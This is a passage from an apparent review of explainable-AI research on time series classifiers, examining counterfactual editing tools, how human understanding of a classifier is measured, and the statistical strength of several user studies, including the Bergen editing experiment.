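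Another safeguard is to compare the edited series with real ones. In the Konstanz tool, the user can look up the most similar recordings, judged by their values, the network's activations or the attributions. Which recordings count as most similar depends on the measure. Adding 0.1 to all six values of a toy day moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.24, and alternately adding and subtracting 0.1 moves it just as far but makes the curve jagged. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) also makes the general point that closeness alone doesn't guarantee a plausible series.

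*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes counterfactuals more realistic by pulling each one towards ten recorded series of the target class. It compares the series using dynamic time warping, which aligns two curves by stretching or compressing time. On a heartbeat dataset, TwoLeadECG, the algorithm always changed the class, and a program that detects unusual series flagged none of the results. M-CELS, a rival method that concentrates on influential time points, changed the class 97% of the time, and the program flagged 12% of its results. But the more realistic counterfactuals altered the series about six times as much in total, so they showed much less precisely which changes were needed to change the class.

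Keeping edits close to recorded series can also rule out real but rare cases. A public holiday on a Tuesday may not resemble any weekday in the training data, but the model will eventually have to classify one. Kostrzewa and colleagues mention a related weakness, which is that pulling a series towards its neighbours in a class with several quite different shapes may produce one that represents none of them well. Schlegel and colleagues observe that a general measure of plausibility is hard to define because plausibility depends on the task and the field.

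Designers can also limit which edits are possible. The heartbeat editor from MIT, for example, offers four edits, none of which lets users test whether one corrupted reading would change the prediction. Software that always moves linked variables together prevents impossible combinations, but it also keeps users from finding out which of them the model relies on.

When an algorithm chooses the counterfactuals, the strictest limit is to show only recorded cases. This may make learning harder, according to Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. Their participants played a game in which they had to work out which plants to feed to aliens. After every second round, the game showed one group the closest choice that would have worked better, while the other group saw only better choices from the training data.

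Kuhl and colleagues had expected the second group, which saw realistic examples, to learn more. But among the 74 people they analysed, the first group had significantly more aliens by the last two of the 12 rounds. The groups did not differ significantly in naming the plants that mattered. Realistic examples might help a cardiologist more, because these participants had no existing knowledge of what aliens eat for the examples to build on.

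A tool can also warn users without restricting their edits. In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn told some participants that the system learns correlations and that its explanations don't show what causes higher salaries. These participants were less inclined to recommend acting on the factors, and no longer differed significantly from people who had seen only the prediction. An editing tool could show a similar warning beside the curve, and another when an edited series is unlike anything in the training data. But people don't always heed what they read, as the two experts who misread XAIVIER's scores showed. Users who do heed a warning may dismiss an odd-looking edit that has exposed a real fault.

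## How understanding of a classifier is measured

After using an editing tool, a user may have wrong beliefs about the classifier. Researchers have to test the user to find out, and the result depends on which test they use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three ways to evaluate explanations. Researchers can test them with experts doing their real work, test them with people doing a simplified task, or compute a score, such as sparsity, without human participants. Computed scores are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of explanation works.

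Experiments with simplified tasks measure understanding in four main ways:

- In forward simulation, a person predicts what the model will output for new inputs.
- In a question about a change, a person sees an input and the model's output for it, and predicts the output after a particular change.
- A person states the model's rule in words.
- A person rates their own understanding.

Researchers often call questions about a change to the input "counterfactual simulation", a term that covers two tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for asking people what they would have to change to get a particular output, which is close to editing a series by hand. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people an edited input and asked them to predict the model's output, because this is easier to do on a large scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term in this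 second sense.

### Predicting an output and predicting the effect of a change

Suppose a user of the toy classifier has come to believe that it labels a day a weekend when the last three values are low. In fact, it uses only the first three. Here is how this user would answer three questions:

| Question | Classifier's prediction | User's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | Weekend | Weekend |
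| (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8) | Weekday | Weekday |
| The second day, with each of the last three values lowered by 0.6 | Weekday | Weekend |

The first two questions test forward simulation, and the user gets both right. If busy starts and quiet ends always occurred together in the recorded days, the user could answer any number of such questions correctly. The last question exposes the error because it is about an edit that separates two features that go together in the recordings.

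Hand editing should help most with questions about how a change to a series affects the classifier's output, since users have been practising this. Someone who has flattened a few evenings has already seen how the classifier responds to that change. Forward simulation on recorded series is harder, because users have to apply what they learned from their edits to predict the output for a series they have never edited. Håvardstun and colleagues used this harder test in their experiment with the Bergen tool, with only real, unedited test series.

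Questions about how changing a series would affect the classifier's prediction also have weaknesses. They may test only what a person knows about that one series, and the changed series may be unrealistic. Hase and Bansal, for example, used a program to alter film reviews and admit that no real review would contain the resulting wording.

People also find such questions harder. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people written rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens. They recruited 900 people and analyzed the 367 who passed the practice questions. With the rules in front of them, participants chose a suitable item, checked a suggested one, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would alter the answer. In all six experiments, estimated accuracy was lowest on the questions about a change, even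 though guessing would get half of them right. One likely reason is that people have to apply the rules twice, before and after the change. A lower score on these questions than in forward simulation therefore doesn't show that people understand less about changes.

An explanation may also help with only one kind of question. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on undergraduates. Explanations that showed the most similar known case raised accuracy on questions about a change by 9.5 percentage points. In forward simulation, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, well within the range of chance. The gain is not very secure, since it was the only significant result among ten comparisons (p = 0.032). Participants also had to remember the explanations in forward simulation, but could see them while answering questions about a change. Even so, a study of an editing tool that uses only forward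 simulation could miss a real benefit.

The test closest to hand editing asks people to make the change themselves. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed 340 participants six attributes of a wine or a mushroom and asked them to change one so that a neural network would predict the other class. On the wine data, participants who had learned from a weight for each attribute succeeded 43.6% of the time, and those who had learned from a decision tree 26.8%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report much higher forward simulation scores, between about 64% and 79%, and attribute the difference to the harder reasoning needed to choose a change.

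The two tests also have different baselines. A participant who guesses gets about half of the two-class forward questions right, but a random edit may succeed far less often. For some inputs, such as the toy weekday, no permitted change to a single value can succeed, no matter how well the participant knows the model.

### What a guesser scores

On a two-class test, a guesser has a probability of 1/2 of getting each question right. The probability of getting at least k of n questions right is

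P(at least k of n) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. For at least 7 of 10, this gives (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 17%. For at least 14 of 20, which is also a score of 70%, the probability is about 6%. For at least 16 of 20, it is only 0.6%.

If 20 people guessed every answer on a ten-question, two-choice test, three or four of them would probably score 70% or more. A short test therefore can't show whether a particular person understands the model. Group averages vary much less. If 50 people guessed on 20 such questions each, their average would be between about 47% and 53% in 95% of experiments.

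People can do better than guessing without understanding the model. If 15 of 20 test series are weekdays, someone who always answers "weekday" scores 75%. If the classifier is correct on about 95% of days, someone who can recognise a Melbourne weekend can score about 95% by naming the real class. Hase and Bansal prevented both by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, so someone who always names the real class gets exactly half the answers right.

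Participants were also tested on different examples from the ones explained to them. This keeps them from reading the answer off the explanation, since some explanations include the model's predicted probability.

### Stating the rule and rating oneself

Asking people to state the classifier's rule can reveal a wrong belief behind correct predictions. But people can use a pattern that they can't describe, and they can name the right feature without knowing how it affects the output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that heat maps for an image classifier helped participants learn about some of the features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images.

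Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but people often overestimate how much they understand. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies, with 40 and 107 participants, in which people without technical training interpreted attributions. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

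Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system made its prediction. For film reviews, they estimate that a rating of 5 instead of 4 goes with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may be slightly informative or not informative at all.

### An experiment with misplaced heat maps

In a study of 200 people, Baer and colleagues combined forward simulation, stated rules and self-ratings to test whether people understand a classifier better when its attributions are more correct.

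The study used synthetic data so that the correct attributions would be known. Each series was a random walk of 200 points, in which every value is the previous one plus a random step. The study added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B at a random place in each series. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot. The "AI" whose decisions participants had to predict was not a trained model and always gave the true class.

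A heat map on each curve highlighted the peak or valley that determined its class, with some noise to make it look like a real attribution. One group saw fully correct heat maps. For the other three, Baer and colleagues moved the highlighted stretch sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley. The shift was 13 or 14 points in the 55% group. Even a correct heat map showed only where to look, so participants still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other.

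All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 134 reported having no technical background. They first predicted the class of 20 series and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. The curves had heat maps in both rounds.

| Heat map correctness | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
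| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues registered five comparisons and set a margin of 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 questions. For each comparison, they tested whether accuracy was lower with the less correct heat maps and, separately, whether the data ruled out a loss of 10 points or more. They called a loss "meaningful" if they detected it and could not rule out that it was at least 10 points. If neither test gave a clear answer, the comparison was inconclusive.

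| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful loss |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful loss |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful loss |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

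The step from 100% to 85% may have lowered participants' scores by almost 15 points, or not at all. Scores in these two groups varied so much that about 50 people in each were too few to tell. The result is therefore not evidence that small errors in an attribution are harmless.

A steady decline in accuracy that stops near chance would fit the data about as well as Baer and colleagues' suggestion that further errors make little difference below a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. The losses at the first two steps were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. The 70% group was already only 4.4 points above chance, so further errors could not have lowered accuracy much more unless people had done worse than guessing.

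The averages combine people who learned the pattern with people who didn't. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right, a score almost nobody would reach by guessing. Many of the others scored near 10. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15. Less correct heat maps mainly reduced the number of people who learned the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

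It is unclear why so many people failed with perfect heat maps. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across the four groups, including six in the 100% group, described only the highlighted areas, not the curve. Some of them may not have realised they needed to look at the curve's shape.

The answers to this question didn't always match the test scores. In the 100% group, 12 of the 14 people who named peaks or valleys also got at least 16 questions right. But of the 23 people who scored that high, nine named a wrong pattern and two named none. In the 85% group, 17 people named the right pattern, and only eight of them scored that high. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because a brief mention of "peaks" could be coded as a correct answer. Still, a researcher who used only the test scores would have reached different conclusions about many people than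 one who used only this question.

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including one about whether they understood how the AI worked. These ratings correlated with accuracy only in the 100% group, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. In the 55% group, which did barely better than guessing, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group.

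This analysis was exploratory, and with about 50 people per group, each correlation is uncertain by almost 0.3 in either direction. If the pattern is real, people's confidence is least informative when the attributions are wrong, and users of a real tool usually can't tell whether they are.

Every group saw heat maps, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without any. It also can't show whether the low scores at 70% and 55% arose because the misplaced heat maps drew attention away from the right stretch or because they gave too little information.

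### Editing in the wrong place

Attributions also suggest where users of editing tools might make their first change, so an attribution that misplaces the decisive region may lead them to edit the wrong part of the series. This is an inference from the results of Baer and colleagues, whose participants could not edit anything. The same problem could affect the Bergen tool, because its counterfactuals depend on attribution scores.

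Suppose an attribution for the toy weekday (0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) marks the second, third and fourth values when it should mark the first three. A user who replaces each marked value v with 1 − v gets (0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7). The weekend probability rises from 0.17 to 0.69 and the class changes. The edit seems to confirm the attribution, although the fourth value has no effect and the first value, which the user didn't edit, has one. To notice the mistake, the user would have to edit the values at the edges of the marked stretch separately.

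A completely wrong attribution might do less harm. If it marked only the last three values, the same kind of edit would change nothing, giving the user a reason to distrust it. Editing may therefore help users notice badly misplaced attributions more than slightly misplaced ones. An experiment could test this by varying how accurate the heat maps are, letting only half of the participants edit, and asking everyone to predict the effects of new changes.

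## The experiment that tested editing of time series

In 2024, Håvardstun and colleagues tested whether people predict a classifier's output better after editing series than after only looking at examples. Theirs is the only controlled comparison found so far that isolates the effect of editing time series. The people who could edit scored slightly lower than the others, but the experiment was too small to show that editing did any harm.

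### Three groups and three classifiers

The 65 volunteers were informatics researchers or students on a university informatics course, and they received no payment. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups, each with a different kind of training:

- The prototype group saw six prototypes for each dataset, three from each class.
- The counterfactual group saw the prototypes together with a counterfactual example for each.
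- The editing group saw the same pairs and could also edit the prototypes and see the model's response.

Participants saw the prototypes one at a time, then all together on a final screen. The test was forward simulation on ten real series picked at random from the dataset. Participants couldn't go back to the prototypes during the test. They trained and took the test for up to three datasets, each with its own classifier. Every series had 24 hourly values.

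| Dataset | What a series records | Classes | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian power demand | Electricity use in Italian households | Winter or summer | 98% |
| Chinatown | Pedestrians at a Melbourne street corner | Weekend or weekday | 96% |
| Car charging | Power demand at a charging station | Weekend or weekday | 57% |

The first two datasets are public benchmarks, and the third comes from Eviny. Håvardstun and colleagues wanted short series on subjects anyone can understand, but avoided datasets whose classes were easy to tell apart or to describe in words.

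### The scores

The results table gives the percentage of answers that matched the model's prediction, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Group | Italian power demand | Chinatown | Car charging | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9 ± 10 (170) | 79.4 ± 13 (170) | 65.3 ± 14 (170) | 70.2 ± 14 (510) |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9 ± 17 (160) | 81.3 ± 13 (160) | 54.4 ± 21 (160) | 65.9 ± 20 (480) |
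| Prototypes, counterfactuals and editing | 60.2 ± 16 (240) | 76.2 ± 22 (210) | 55.7 ± 13 (230) | 64.0 ± 20 (680) |
| All groups | 62.7 ± 15 (570) | 79.0 ± 17 (540) | 58.4 ± 17 (560) | 66.7 ± 19 (1,670) |

Each person answered ten questions per dataset, so 17 people in the prototype group, 16 in the counterfactual group and between 21 and 24 in the editing group completed the questions for each dataset. The overall percentages are averages of the percentages for each dataset. Counting every answer equally would lower the editing group's result from 64.0% to 63.6%.

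Håvardstun and colleagues describe the overall 66.7% as clearly better than guessing, and as satisfactory for such complicated classifications. But on Chinatown, 50% is too low a bar. About five days in seven are weekdays and the model is nearly always right, so someone who answered "weekday" every time would score about 71% on a typical random selection. The participants averaged 79%. (The paper's table of datasets lists an even split for Chinatown and a split of 104 to 259 for the Italian data. The two rows look interchanged, since 104 out of 363 is almost exactly two sevenths.)

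Every group saw prototypes, so the experiment can't show how much the prototypes themselves taught anyone.

### How much of the gap could be chance

The paper reports no significance test, so the rough one below is calculated from its table. It assumes each ± is a standard deviation over the scores that individual people got on individual datasets. The paper doesn't define the symbol, but this assumption fits the numbers. In the prototype group, for example, spreads of 10, 13 and 14 around the three dataset averages combine to an overall spread of 14, which matches the table.

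The prototype group produced 51 such scores and the editing group 68. The standard error of the difference between them, which is the typical amount by which chance would move it from one repetition of the experiment to the next, is then

√(14²/51 + 20²/68) ≈ 3.1 points

The gap of 6.2 points is about two standard errors. If editing and counterfactuals made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about 5% of experiments.

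However, the 51 scores came from only about 17 people, and someone who is good at reading one set of curves is probably good at reading another. If each person's three scores carried no more information than one, the standard error would rise to √(14²/17 + 20²/23), or about 5.4 points, and the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors. The actual standard error lies between this value and the one that treats all the scores as independent.

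The 6.2-point gap also reflects more than editing, because the editing group had counterfactuals too. Only the comparison with the counterfactual group isolates editing, and it shows a gap of 1.9 points.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% range if all scores are independent | 95% range if each person counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals against prototypes | −4.3 | −11.1 to +2.5 | −16.1 to +7.5 |
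| Editing against counterfactuals | −1.9 | −9.3 to +5.5 | −14.7 to +10.9 |
| Editing against prototypes | −6.2 | −12.3 to −0.1 | −16.7 to +4.3 |

So the full set of features is unlikely to have raised scores on this test by more than about 4 points over prototypes alone. Editing by itself could still have raised them by 5 points, or even 10 on the cautious assumption, or it could have lowered them. The data are fairly good evidence that editing brought these participants no large benefit, but poor evidence that it makes people worse at predicting a model.

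### Three possible reasons

Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that non-experts may be unable to make meaningful use of the extra information. If participants ignored it, the groups should have scored about the same. If it distracted them from the prototypes, their scores should have fallen. The actual scores of 70%, 66% and 64% fit either explanation, since differences of this size could easily arise by chance even if the extra information had no effect. A log of the edits would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the editing group may have edited very little. They don't report how many edits anyone made.

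Editing may also have undermined rough rules that would have worked well in the test. Suppose a user of the toy pedestrian classifier believes that a low first value means "weekday". The user then edits a series so that it starts (0.1, 0.9, 0.8), and the model classifies it as a weekend with a probability of 0.60. The rule is wrong, so the user drops it. But if the first three values rise and fall together on recorded days, the rule would have given the right answer for nearly every test series, and a user who never edited would have kept it.

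Participants most often mentioned a rule for Chinatown, that a sharp dip at the beginning means blue and anything else means pink. If editing led people to abandon good rules, the editing group should have fallen furthest behind the other groups on Chinatown. It did fall furthest behind the counterfactual group there, scoring 5.1 points lower on Chinatown, 1.7 lower on the Italian data and 1.3 higher on car charging. But 5.1 points is less than one standard error for groups of 16 and 21 people. Compared with the prototype group, the editing group was least behind on Chinatown (3.2 points) and furthest behind on car charging (9.6).

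The spread of the Chinatown scores is more informative. The standard deviation was 22 points in the editing group and 13 in each of the other two. On a ten-question test, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points if everyone had a 79% chance of getting each answer right, so members of the editing group probably differed in how well they understood the model. Some may have given up a good rule after seeing it fail.

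It is also possible that a couple of people simply mixed up the colours. If 19 of the 21 people averaged 82% and two who swapped pink and blue averaged 20%, the group would have a mean of 76% and a spread of 22, which are the reported figures. The other 19 would then have done as well as the counterfactual group. Individual scores, or the rules that people in each group stated, might show which explanation is right, but the paper includes neither.

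The last suggestion is that the editing group didn't spend enough time. Across all three datasets, the prototype group spent an average of 954 seconds, the counterfactual group 934 and the editing group 966, or a little over five minutes per dataset, including the test. The editing group spent only 12 seconds more than the prototype group, which is less than a second for each of the 18 prototypes. Any time they spent editing must therefore have almost entirely replaced time spent studying the examples or answering the questions. Håvardstun and colleagues expected people looking for a better rule to need longer, and they question how careful this group was.

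Within the editing group, however, there was no clear trend between time and accuracy. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a moderate trend is easy to miss with two dozen people, and some participants may have taken longer because they were confused rather than careful. Researchers would have to assign some people more time to find out whether it matters. The paper concludes that users need high motivation and more time to get the full benefit of such a tool. That may be right, but the experiment didn't test it, because no group spent more time.

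### What the test could miss

The test used only real series, although editing produces artificial ones. Suppose the first three values of the toy series average below 0.2 on every recorded weekday and above 0.7 on every recorded weekend day. A user could learn by editing that the class changes when this average is exactly 0.5. In a test on recorded days, that user would do no better than someone who compares each day with a remembered prototype, because no recorded day has an average near 0.5. Using real series is still defensible, since a car owner who gets a warning from Eviny needs to understand a real charging record.

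The test also relied on memory. The prototype group had to remember six curves per dataset, while the other two groups had to remember six pairs, and the editing group may also have seen dozens of altered versions. In real use, people would have the examples on the screen. The result may therefore partly reflect how much people can memorize in a few minutes, not only how much they can work out from an explanation in front of them.

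The car-charging classifier was a strange choice for a test of people's understanding because it was less accurate than always guessing the larger class. Its dataset contains 269 days of one class and 96 of the other, presumably weekdays and weekends. A program that always answered "weekday" would be right about 74% of the time, while the trained network was right only 57% of the time. The questions were still valid, since they were about the network's output, but knowing when people charge their cars was almost no help in answering them. The network got 43% of its predictions wrong, and Håvardstun and colleagues cite earlier work by Ford and Keane, with other kinds of data, in which non-experts had significant difficulty with a classifier's mistakes in an unfamiliar domain.

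The prototype group nevertheless scored 65.3% on car charging, about 10 points more than the other two groups. Perhaps the counterfactuals for such a poor model differed from the prototypes in ways nobody could make sense of, though the gap in scores may also be due to chance. Without this dataset, the averages are 72.7% for prototypes, 71.6% for counterfactuals and 68.2% for editing. Nearly all of the counterfactual group's deficit disappears, but the editing group still comes last.

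The rule for excluding participants may have favoured the prototype group. The researchers discarded people who spent less than a minute on the training and test for a dataset, because nobody could have read the material in that time. A careless participant who only had prototypes to click through could easily finish that fast and be removed, while an equally careless one in the editing group might drag a few points around, take more than a minute and stay in the data. The two conditions without editing did end up with fewer people, but a random division of the 57 people who completed the Italian part would be at least this uneven about a third of the time. The paper doesn't report how many people the rule removed from each group.

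The participants were also unusual lay people because they knew informatics and, unlike the owner of a car that may be faulty, had no stake in the predictions. If they struggled with the editor, an average home owner might struggle more. A cardiologist looking at heartbeats would start with better guesses to test, and the experiment's results don't apply to such experts.

### Later accounts of the result

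An earlier draft by Håvardstun and colleagues, from March 2024, has the same percentages and times as the conference version. The conference version changes "divided" to "randomly divided" in describing how participants were put into groups, an important difference for judging how far to trust the comparison. It also adds the ± figures and the accuracy of the three classifiers. It omits a remark that, as far as the researchers knew, no participant had a background in time series classification, and instead mentions the participants' experience with PCs.

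The group's interpretation of the result soon became firmer. In the original paper, they wrote that the scores "could indicate" that non-experts are not necessarily able to use the extra information. By September 2024, Telle, Ferri and Håvardstun had written in *Optimal Robust Simplifications for Explaining Time Series Classifications* that non-expert users "were not able to make use of this freedom", and that this supports the view that time series are particularly unintuitive. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) repeat the statement almost word for word in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*.

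The data don't support a claim that strong. Some people may have benefited from editing even though the average didn't rise, and the wide spread on Chinatown suggests that results may have varied greatly within the editing group. The experiment also can't show that the lack of improvement is specific to time series, because it didn't compare them with photographs, tables or any other kind of data. People might have gained just as little from five minutes with a tool for editing loan applications.

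Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment as of December 2026. XAI's *Papers*, the Bergen project's list of publications, lists no repetition, and the follow-up by Marti-Perez and colleagues tested simplified curves on a language model instead of on people. A repetition would need to be much larger. The scores vary so much that an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gain from editing would require between about 85 and 250 people per group, depending on how closely each person's three scores agree. Baer and colleagues had about 50 people per group in their heat map study, and the Bergen groups that differed only in editing had 16 and at most 24 per dataset.

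## Experiments on interactive explanations for other kinds of data

The Bergen experiment had about 20 people per group. Researchers have run larger experiments with models that classify forms, tables or short texts. In some of them, participants could also change an input and see the new output.

### From forms to curves

Learning about a model by editing its input should be easier when the input is a short form than when it is a time series. If editing doesn't help people understand a model with seven fields, it is unlikely to help with a 500-point recording of engine noise. A positive result with forms is weaker evidence that editing would help with time series.

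Fields have names, but a user editing a curve must first decide that some part of it, such as "the morning" or "the dip at the start", is worth changing. There are also far fewer fields than time points. Seven fields make 21 pairs that a user might want to change together, while 24 hourly values make 276 and 500 time points make 124,750.

Named features have a drawback for researchers, because people already have beliefs about them. Most people would say that better grades help an applicant, even if they had learned nothing about the model. A lay person would have no such belief about a stretch of engine noise.

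The models in these experiments are often simpler too. Several are linear, meaning they multiply each field by a fixed weight and add up the results. What a user learns from one edit therefore applies to other inputs, as with the toy pedestrian classifier.

### A gain from editing applications

The clearest evidence in favour of editing comes from Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They asked 199 online workers to learn how an algorithm sorts graduate school applications into four classes, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The algorithm was a linear model with 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades.

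Two groups could change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, while two others could only scroll through fixed profiles and their decisions. In each pair, one group also had a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

The test had 12 questions. In five, participants had to predict the algorithm's decision on a profile or pick the strongest of three applicants. In four, they had to choose which of several changes would help an applicant most. In the other three, they had to predict the effect of increasing an attribute whose name was hidden, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

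| What participants had | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable profile | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Editable profile and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Editing added about 1.8 correct answers without the chart and 1.5 with it, or roughly 14 percentage points. Each difference is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It also took people a little over four minutes longer. (The paper gives larger figures, 2.06 answers and 4.75 minutes. Its coefficients fit together only if the baseline for those figures mixes the fixed-profile group with the people who saw just a list.)

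It is unclear whether participants could still use the tool during the test. Cheng and colleagues write that people explored the interface and then completed a survey, but they also describe the time as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If so, a participant could have typed in the profile from a question and read off the decision, and part of the gain would reflect access to the algorithm rather than knowledge of how it works.

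### More control or more information

Even if the editor was closed, the groups differed in more than their control over the edits. Suppose two groups study the toy pedestrian classifier. One sees six days with their predictions, and the other sees the same six days and makes 40 edits, so it sees 46 predictions in total. If the second group does better, the reason may be that its members chose the edits themselves, or only that they saw 40 more predictions. In the second case, someone who watched the edits without choosing them might have learned just as much.

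If the benefit comes from seeing the extra predictions rather than from editing, a designer could pick 40 informative examples and leave out the editor. Researchers could test this by pairing each person who edits with one who watches a replay of that session, but none of the experiments described here did so.

More information can help users even without extra control. *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory study with 112 people and a model that decides on loan applications. People who saw several counterfactual examples scored higher on objective understanding and satisfaction than people who saw one. The study also tested aids for comparing the examples, such as filters and highlighted differences. Participants' written comments on these aids were encouraging, but the statistical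 result concerned the number of examples.

Another experiment with a positive result has the same problem to a greater degree. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025), participants played a game adapted from the one by Kuhl and colleagues, choosing leaves of five plants from menus to find a healthy diet for an alien. Two groups then received counterfactuals that took their choices into account, one group from UFCE and the other from DiCE. UFCE looks for the nearest successful change to one, two or three plants within the user's limits, while DiCE also tries to make its suggestions differ from one another. A control group received no explanations.

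After exclusions, 70 of the 101 participants remained: 20 with UFCE, 26 with DiCE and 24 controls. Both groups with counterfactuals scored higher in the game than the controls, and the UFCE group also scored higher than the DiCE group (p = 0.022 after correction for multiple comparisons). But players could raise their scores just by following the suggestions. When Suffian and colleagues asked participants which plants mattered, both counterfactual groups again did better than the controls, with no sign of a difference between the two (corrected p = 1). With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

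The experiment shows that counterfactuals helped compared with having none, and that one algorithm led to better game scores than another. It can't show whether user input helped, because both counterfactual groups provided it.

### An attempt to equalise the information

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) aim to separate the effect of giving users control from the effect of giving them more information. They argue that many earlier comparisons gave the interactive group more information, which may explain part of any gain.

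Their participants studied a classifier with five numerical features, labelled only A to E, and an outcome F that was either 0 or 1. A, B and C determined the outcome. D and E depended on each other but did not affect the outcome. Participants had to work out how the features were related and could not use outside knowledge.

In a 30-minute session, participants could choose among ten cases, all in class 0, and press a button to get ten counterfactuals for the chosen case. They could do this as often as they liked. The software searched for the counterfactuals by minimising a loss much like the one by Wachter and colleagues:

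L = penalty + Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / spanᵢ

The penalty is 100 if the class has not changed and 0 if it has. The second part adds up how far each feature has moved from its original value xᵢ to its new value x′ᵢ, as a share of the feature's range. The weight wᵢ determines how much a change to that feature costs. The three conditions differed in who set the weights:

- In the fixed condition, all weights stayed equal.
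- In the system-varied condition, the software drew new weights at random for every set of counterfactuals. Each feature also had a 15% chance of being off limits.
- In the user-controlled condition, participants set the weights with sliders and could put any feature off limits.

Participants in the last group influenced which features the algorithm changed, and the algorithm chose the values. This is close to the middle way that Schlegel and Seidl suggest for time series. No one in any group edited an input directly, as a user does when dragging a point and watching the prediction.

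The 64 participants were described as non-experts, but all studied technical subjects, 30 of them computer science. Of the 64, 40 said they knew nothing about methods for explaining AI. Kölmel and colleagues tested whether participants could name the features that affect F, predict the class of new cases, and say which change would flip a prediction. They also asked for ratings. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

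| Measure | Fixed | System-varied | User-controlled | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 (1.36) | 7.67 (1.60) | 7.43 (1.66) | F = 0.23, not significant |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.27 (1.78) | 3.52 (1.44) | 3.05 (1.50) | F = 3.33, p < 0.05 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.60 (1.13) | 4.79 (0.95) | 4.88 (1.07) | F = 0.40, not significant |
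| Mental demand | 10.09 (2.24) | 12.43 (3.60) | 14.61 (3.56) | F = 10.89, p < 0.01 |
| Frustration | 9.27 (3.04) | 7.90 (2.74) | 12.76 (3.03) | F = 15.25, p < 0.01 |

F is the ratio of the variation between the groups to the variation within them, and a value near or below 1 is consistent with chance alone. The condition accounted for about 10% of the variation in self-rated understanding, 26% in mental demand and 33% in frustration.

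With about 21 people per group, the 95% range for the effect of user control on objective understanding, compared with fixed settings, is roughly −1.2 to +0.6 points out of 10. This is consistent with a small benefit but not with one as large as the 14 percentage points in the admissions experiment, at least for this task and this kind of control. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for extra control to make a difference.

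The groups also didn't see exactly the same information. People with fixed settings generated about one set of counterfactuals for each case they selected, presumably because pressing the button again showed them little new. The other two groups generated more sets per case, under changing settings, and so saw a wider variety of counterfactuals. This strengthens the result, because people who had both control and more varied examples still didn't score higher.

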